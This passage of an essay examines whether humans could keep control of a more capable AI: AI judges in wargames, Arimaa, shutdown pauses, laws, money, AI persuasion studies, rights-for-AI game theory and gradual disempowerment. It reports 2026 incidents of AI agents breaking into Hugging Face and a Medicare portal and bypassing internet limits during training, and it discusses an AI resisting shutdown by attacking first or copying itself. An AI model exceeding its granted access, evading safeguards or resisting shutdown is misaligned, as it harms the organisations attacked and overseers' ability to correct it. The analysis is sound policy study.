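Replacing one judge with the other changed only about 3 percentage points more outcomes than this, and nine games are too few to be sure of the difference. A judge's freedom therefore affected its consistency more than the choice of model did.

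Averages can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out. One of the exercise's conclusions depended on 190 rulings and held up under each adjudicator's first set of rulings. Another depended on 15, and its support shifted every time Epstein re-ran a judge.

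This is a serious problem for testing inventiveness, because when one surprise decides a game, the outcome may depend on a single ruling. At the rates Epstein found, running a free AI judge again would reverse that ruling about one time in seven. The rate could be higher for a move with no precedent, since his players followed a script and did not try to invent any. The judges on the panel could have signalled doubt by answering that they were not sure, but none did in 1,511 rulings.

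A consistent judge can still be wrong, and Epstein did not measure which rulings were correct. His rulebook also accepts the player's own estimate of the odds, which is a weakness. A player who claims a 90 per cent chance of success instead of 60 lowers the target from 9 to 3. An AI that described its plans confidently would therefore do well even if the plans were bad.

Epstein's preprint has not been peer reviewed and covers a single exercise. He founded the consultancy that ran the exercise, and it sells wargames and could profit if more people adopt these methods. He plans to have two wargamers rule on 40 of the actions without seeing the AI judges' decisions, which would begin to test how accurate those decisions are.

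### An experiment that would test inventiveness

None of these studies tests whether a model can find a workable rule change that skilled people would miss. An experiment could test this in five steps.

1. The organisers write new fictional crises, with enough detail about each country's laws, banks, factories and allies for players to find unexpected uses for them. A model can then borrow ideas from history, but cannot simply recall what a real country did in the same crisis.
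2. Experienced people, a model working alone, and people assisted by a model all receive the same briefing. Each team submits five moves in its own words.
3. Before seeing any moves, an opposing team lists everything it is preparing for. If a move is missing from the list, the organisers ask whether the team had thought of it and dismissed it or had never had it in mind.
4. An editor rewrites every move in the same style and at the same length, so that nobody can tell which ones came from a model.
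5. Specialists who don't know the source rate each move separately for novelty and feasibility. They also estimate what it would cost, whose cooperation it would need and how long the opponent would take to respond.

The specialists should be people, because AI judges tend to favour text written by the same model as themselves. Several specialists should rate each move, and some should rate it again weeks later, so that the organisers can measure how consistent the ratings are, as Epstein did with his judges.

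Consistent experts may still share mistaken beliefs, as French commanders did in 1940. To check for this, the organisers could mix disguised historical moves in with the others, including some that worked and some that failed. If the experts reject Germany's attack through the Ardennes, which worked, but approve of Britain's almost all-tank brigades, which failed, their feasibility ratings deserve little trust.

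Limiting every team to five moves prevents a model from winning just by proposing more moves than the others. A second version could let the model write thousands of ideas and choose the best five, which would test its judgement as well as its imagination.

The experiment could also test whether a model can win people's cooperation. If a plan requires an insurer to cancel a policy, someone who has worked in insurance could play the insurer's manager and decide whether to agree. That person should have something to lose by agreeing to a bad plan, such as part of a cash payment.

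The experiment would need many more teams than a typical wargame. Suppose one in ten of the human teams' moves is feasible and new to the opponent, compared with one in five of the model's. The organisers would need about 200 moves from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. At five moves a team, that means 40 human teams, or more if each team's moves resemble one another. This would be expensive, because good simulations already require expert organisers and a lot of time from trained participants, as Solopova and colleagues point out.

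If the model's moves were more novel but less feasible, that would match what researchers found when they carried out AI-written research ideas. If its moves were both more novel and more feasible, and opponents had anticipated fewer of them, that would directly support the search argument. If people using a model did as well as the model alone, that would support Barak and Edelman's view that humans with AI tools can keep up.

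## Can humans offset an AI's skill by controlling the rules?

At the start of a conflict with an AI, humans would own the computers it runs on, write the laws, hold the money and decide whose authority to accept. Someone who is losing to a chess program can unplug the computer. If people could do something similar in every contest they were losing, they would not need to match the AI's skill.

To use any of these levers, people have to notice that they are losing, agree on a response and carry it out in time.

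### Board games with new rules

People have already tried changing a game to stop computers from winning. After Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, the computer engineer Omar Syed and his son Aamir invented Arimaa, a game played with a chess set but designed to be easy for people and hard for machines. Syed published the rules in 2002 and offered $10,000 for the first program to beat three top players on an ordinary computer.

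A turn in Arimaa consists of up to four steps, which gives a player about 17,000 options on average, compared with about 35 in chess. A program that could search eight turns ahead for each player in chess could search only about three in Arimaa. Players choose their own starting positions from almost 65 million arrangements, so a program could not rely on memorised openings. Captures are rare, so counting pieces gives little idea of who is ahead.

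Humans stayed ahead of computers at Arimaa for 13 years, until a program won seven of nine games against three top players in 2015. The new rules helped, but the lead probably also lasted because far fewer programmers worked on Arimaa than on chess.

AlphaZero needed much less time to adapt. For *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues trained it from scratch on nine altered versions of chess, including one that banned castling, one that let pawns move sideways and one that let players capture their own pieces. AlphaZero could play the equivalent of decades of human games within a day, and it used the new moves in a large share of its games. Tomašev and colleagues had no other strong players of these versions to test it against, so they relied partly on the judgement of Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study.

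Arimaa exploited a weakness of the programs of its time, which depended on searching many moves ahead. If a system can practise under the new rules, changing them helps people only until it has retrained. A change to the rules of chess would also deprive human players of centuries of knowledge about openings.

Neither case tests a rule change in the middle of a game. Each version of AlphaZero learned its rules before it played. A copy trained on ordinary chess would have had no practice with sideways pawns, and an AI facing a new banking law might be just as unprepared. People could also take away something the AI needs to take part in the conflict at all, which no change to the rules of chess does.

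### Switching off the computers

A company can stop an AI in its own data centre without asking a court or a parliament. The factories that make advanced chips are chokepoints, so a few governments acting together could also limit an AI's supply of computing power.

Events in 2026 give some idea of how fast companies can act. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably done it (*OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). It then paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

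On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped that training run and, within five days, announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models.

Once these companies knew about a problem, they acted within days or weeks, even though a pause gives rivals a chance to catch up. Noticing a problem was harder, since OpenAI did not identify its own agents until a week after the July attack ended. Each company could act alone but could not make its competitors stop. Pausing training also leaves earlier models running for customers.

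The pauses don't show what would happen if an AI tried to prevent one. It might copy itself to computers its owner doesn't control, and the owner would have to find every copy and get other companies to delete them. People may also hesitate to turn off a system that hospitals and banks depend on, because doing so would harm patients and customers immediately, while the danger from leaving it on might still be uncertain.

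### Passing laws

A government can use the law to stop companies that won't stop voluntarily, but only if it knows what is happening. In June 2026 OpenAI agents gained access to a portal for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew about this in August but didn't report it to the government until September, so the people with legal authority to respond had no report from the company for about three months.

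Agreement can come quickly if it is not binding. On 29 September, less than eleven weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

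A binding law would take longer and could still fail. An AI or its owner could look for a gap in the wording, as the Philippines' lawyers did with China's opt-out, or move to a country without the law. Legislators may also depend on AI systems to explain what the technology can do and draft the rules for it.

### Cutting off money

An AI that wants more computing power has to get someone to pay for it. Banks can freeze accounts, customers can stop buying, and investors can refuse to fund the next data centre. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and that workers have received about 60 per cent of its income for over a century. People can therefore influence companies by boycotting them or going on strike.

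To cut off an AI's income, people would have to trace which businesses it earns money from. A bank can freeze an account within minutes of receiving an order, but a boycott needs thousands or millions of people to give up something useful, and each of them may prefer to leave the sacrifice to others. The people best placed to cut off a profitable AI are often those who earn the most from it, so they may be the last to act.

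### Who can persuade the public

The other levers depend on legitimacy, because people have to accept that whoever gives an order has the right to give it. Engineers must be willing to shut down the system when officials tell them to, and voters must support those officials. Guerrillas similarly depend on the help of villagers. An AI that was better than its opponents at persuading people could weaken every lever at once.

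Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, without knowing whether it was a person or an AI, and rated the policy again. A control group discussed a non-political topic with a chatbot.

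The human persuaders had strong reasons to try hard, because the best in most groups won up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, also helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
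| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the AI's lead over them from 6.0 points to 4.1, measured against the AI's results in the same experiment. But the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

The AI did no better than coached debaters when the researchers changed the rules so that it had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Its advantage had come mainly from making more factual claims, about 37 in a conversation compared with 12 under the limit. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants largely could not tell which persuaders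 were making things up.

People could try to impose such a speed limit outside the laboratory, but they would need to detect AI-written messages and enforce the limit on every company that provides them. An AI trying to win power would have no reason to obey the limit.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had collected over £800,000 for the same charity.

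These effects mostly faded. In September 2026 the researchers again contacted participants from the first three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that the participants had volunteered for paid surveys and were talking to strangers. People may trust a friend or a familiar politician more than a stranger. Agreeing with a policy on hospitals or taxes is much easier than agreeing to let an AI control the army. Still, a temporary change of mind can be enough if it comes just before a vote, or if an engineer has only an hour to decide whether to shut down a system.

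### Keeping capability from becoming power

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit an AI's power in advance than wait until people have to intervene. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes a system's capability from its power to affect the world. For example, an AI might be brilliant at managing investments, but it cannot spend a pension fund's money unless somebody gives it access. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay on the debate, explains that people who fear superintelligence tend to assume that capability will lead to power, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions and regulation can prevent this.

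Humans can give an AI system only the access its task requires and install circuit breakers, which stop it automatically when something unusual happens. Auditors can check its work, and engineers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. These methods save time in a crisis because people have agreed on the response beforehand.

An AI that is good at hacking can use that skill to gain power people didn't give it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, which OpenAI had not meant them to access. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, rejects the idea that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs. The July attack supports that objection, although it doesn't show that stricter limits would also have failed.

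Barak and Edelman expect AI tools to help people set such limits. They illustrate their view that humans with these tools can keep up by imagining a company with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against one run entirely by AI. The human-led company would have most of its rival's technical skill, so the rival's main advantage would be a cleverer chief executive, which Barak and Edelman expect to matter little.

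They also argue that safety researchers have focused too much on giving AI good goals and too little on prevention and deterrence. With AI tools, people might verify far more software than they can now, which would protect it against human criminals as well as hostile machines.

The argument is strongest when people can check what a tool has done. A mathematical proof that a program is secure is valid whoever found it, but advice about an opponent's intentions is only as reliable as the adviser. This would be a serious problem if the adviser were a copy of the AI that people were fighting. Short-term systems may be unable to have a goal such as taking over the world, as Barak and Edelman say, but a system can do serious damage without one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a limited test.

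### Offering an AI trade instead of war

Humans could also use their control of the law to make conflict less attractive to the AI. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, expect that under current law, a company that discovers its AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. They expect the AI to want to prevent this, because it could not achieve its goals afterwards. Each side would therefore have a reason to disable the other first.

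In their basic model, each side chooses whether to attack the other or leave it alone. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first, then the AI's.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans leave AI alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI holds back, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Humans do better by attacking in both cases, and so does the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

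Legal penalties for an AI that misbehaves would not help much, because it already expects humans to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough, since humans could not convincingly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful. A contract to keep the peace would be similarly weak, because nobody would be left to sue after a successful attack.

One proposal would give AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Humans could then offer computing power in return for, say, a cure for a disease. A court could enforce a bargain of that size. Each successful bargain would make further trade more valuable, and an attack would end that trade.

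Suppose trade adds 3,000 to each side's payoff from peace, so that mutual peace is worth 6,000 to each. Neither side now gains by attacking a peaceful opponent, which brings only 5,000. But each should still attack if it expects the other to attack. If a side thinks its opponent will stay peaceful with probability q, it expects 6,000q from peace and 5,000q + 1,000(1 − q) from attacking. Peace is better only when q is above one half. If trade adds 7,000 instead, peace is better whenever q is above one sixth.

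Trade can therefore make peace possible, but it does not guarantee it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also describes a game in which both peace and mutual attack are stable. In that analysis, an AI has more reason to fight if it expects humans to attack soon. Threatening to use the power switch is risky for this reason, because visible preparations for a shutdown could lead an otherwise peaceful AI to attack first.

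The plan also requires humans to have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein answer that people could still trade with an AI that was better than them at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 pages of research or inspect 10 machines, while a person can write one page or inspect one machine. In the time it takes to inspect a machine, the AI could write 10 pages, but the person could write only one. If the AI paid a person the income from five pages to do an inspection, both would gain.

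This argument shows that trade can benefit both sides, but not that a person could earn enough from it to live on. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials. The AI might prefer a worker's share of electricity to the worker's labour if it could use that electricity to run a machine that inspected more than the worker did. Salib and Goldstein accept that contract and property rights would not remove every cause of catastrophic conflict.

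*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes gradually giving AI systems permanent ownership of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computers they need. An AI that was safe from shutdown would have less reason to attack. As with Schelling's commitments, a promise not to shut it down is convincing only when the promise is hard to break. Humans would therefore give up their fastest means of control, and could not easily take it back if they had misjudged the AI.

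### When institutions stop needing people

All these plans depend on people keeping their influence. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose it gradually, without a war or a sudden jump in AI ability. People influence governments and companies openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because these institutions need their work, taxes and cooperation. This second kind of influence could disappear while elections continued as before.

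Suppose a government gets 80 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages and on the spending those wages support. A general strike would soon force it to negotiate. If AI companies later provide 90 per cent of the revenue, the same strike threatens only a tenth of it. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil income, which are often less responsive to their citizens because they need less from them.

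Soldiers and police are a further check, since even a dictator needs them to carry out his orders and they can refuse. A government with automated surveillance and weapons would need fewer of them. Courts and ministries could also come to depend on AI systems whose reasoning no human official could follow. Officials would then be unable to tell when they should overrule a decision, even though they still had the legal right to do so.

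Humans can lose control of the rules without any AI planning it. A company that replaces its staff with AI can undercut one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind a rival that automates its army. Losing one means of control can also weaken others. For example, a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money on lobbying against laws that would protect them.

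Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account leaves out organised opposition. He argues that all of its feedback loops make things worse, whereas people in real societies react to threats and sometimes reverse a trend. He also expects the prospect of very powerful AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before such systems exist. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through.

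The pauses of 2026 partly support Jedlička, because companies slowed down in response to danger despite competing with each other. But they are weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, which might never produce an incident as obvious as a break-in, since each step could look like an ordinary business decision. Opposition would also be most effective early, while strikers could still stop production and soldiers could still refuse orders.
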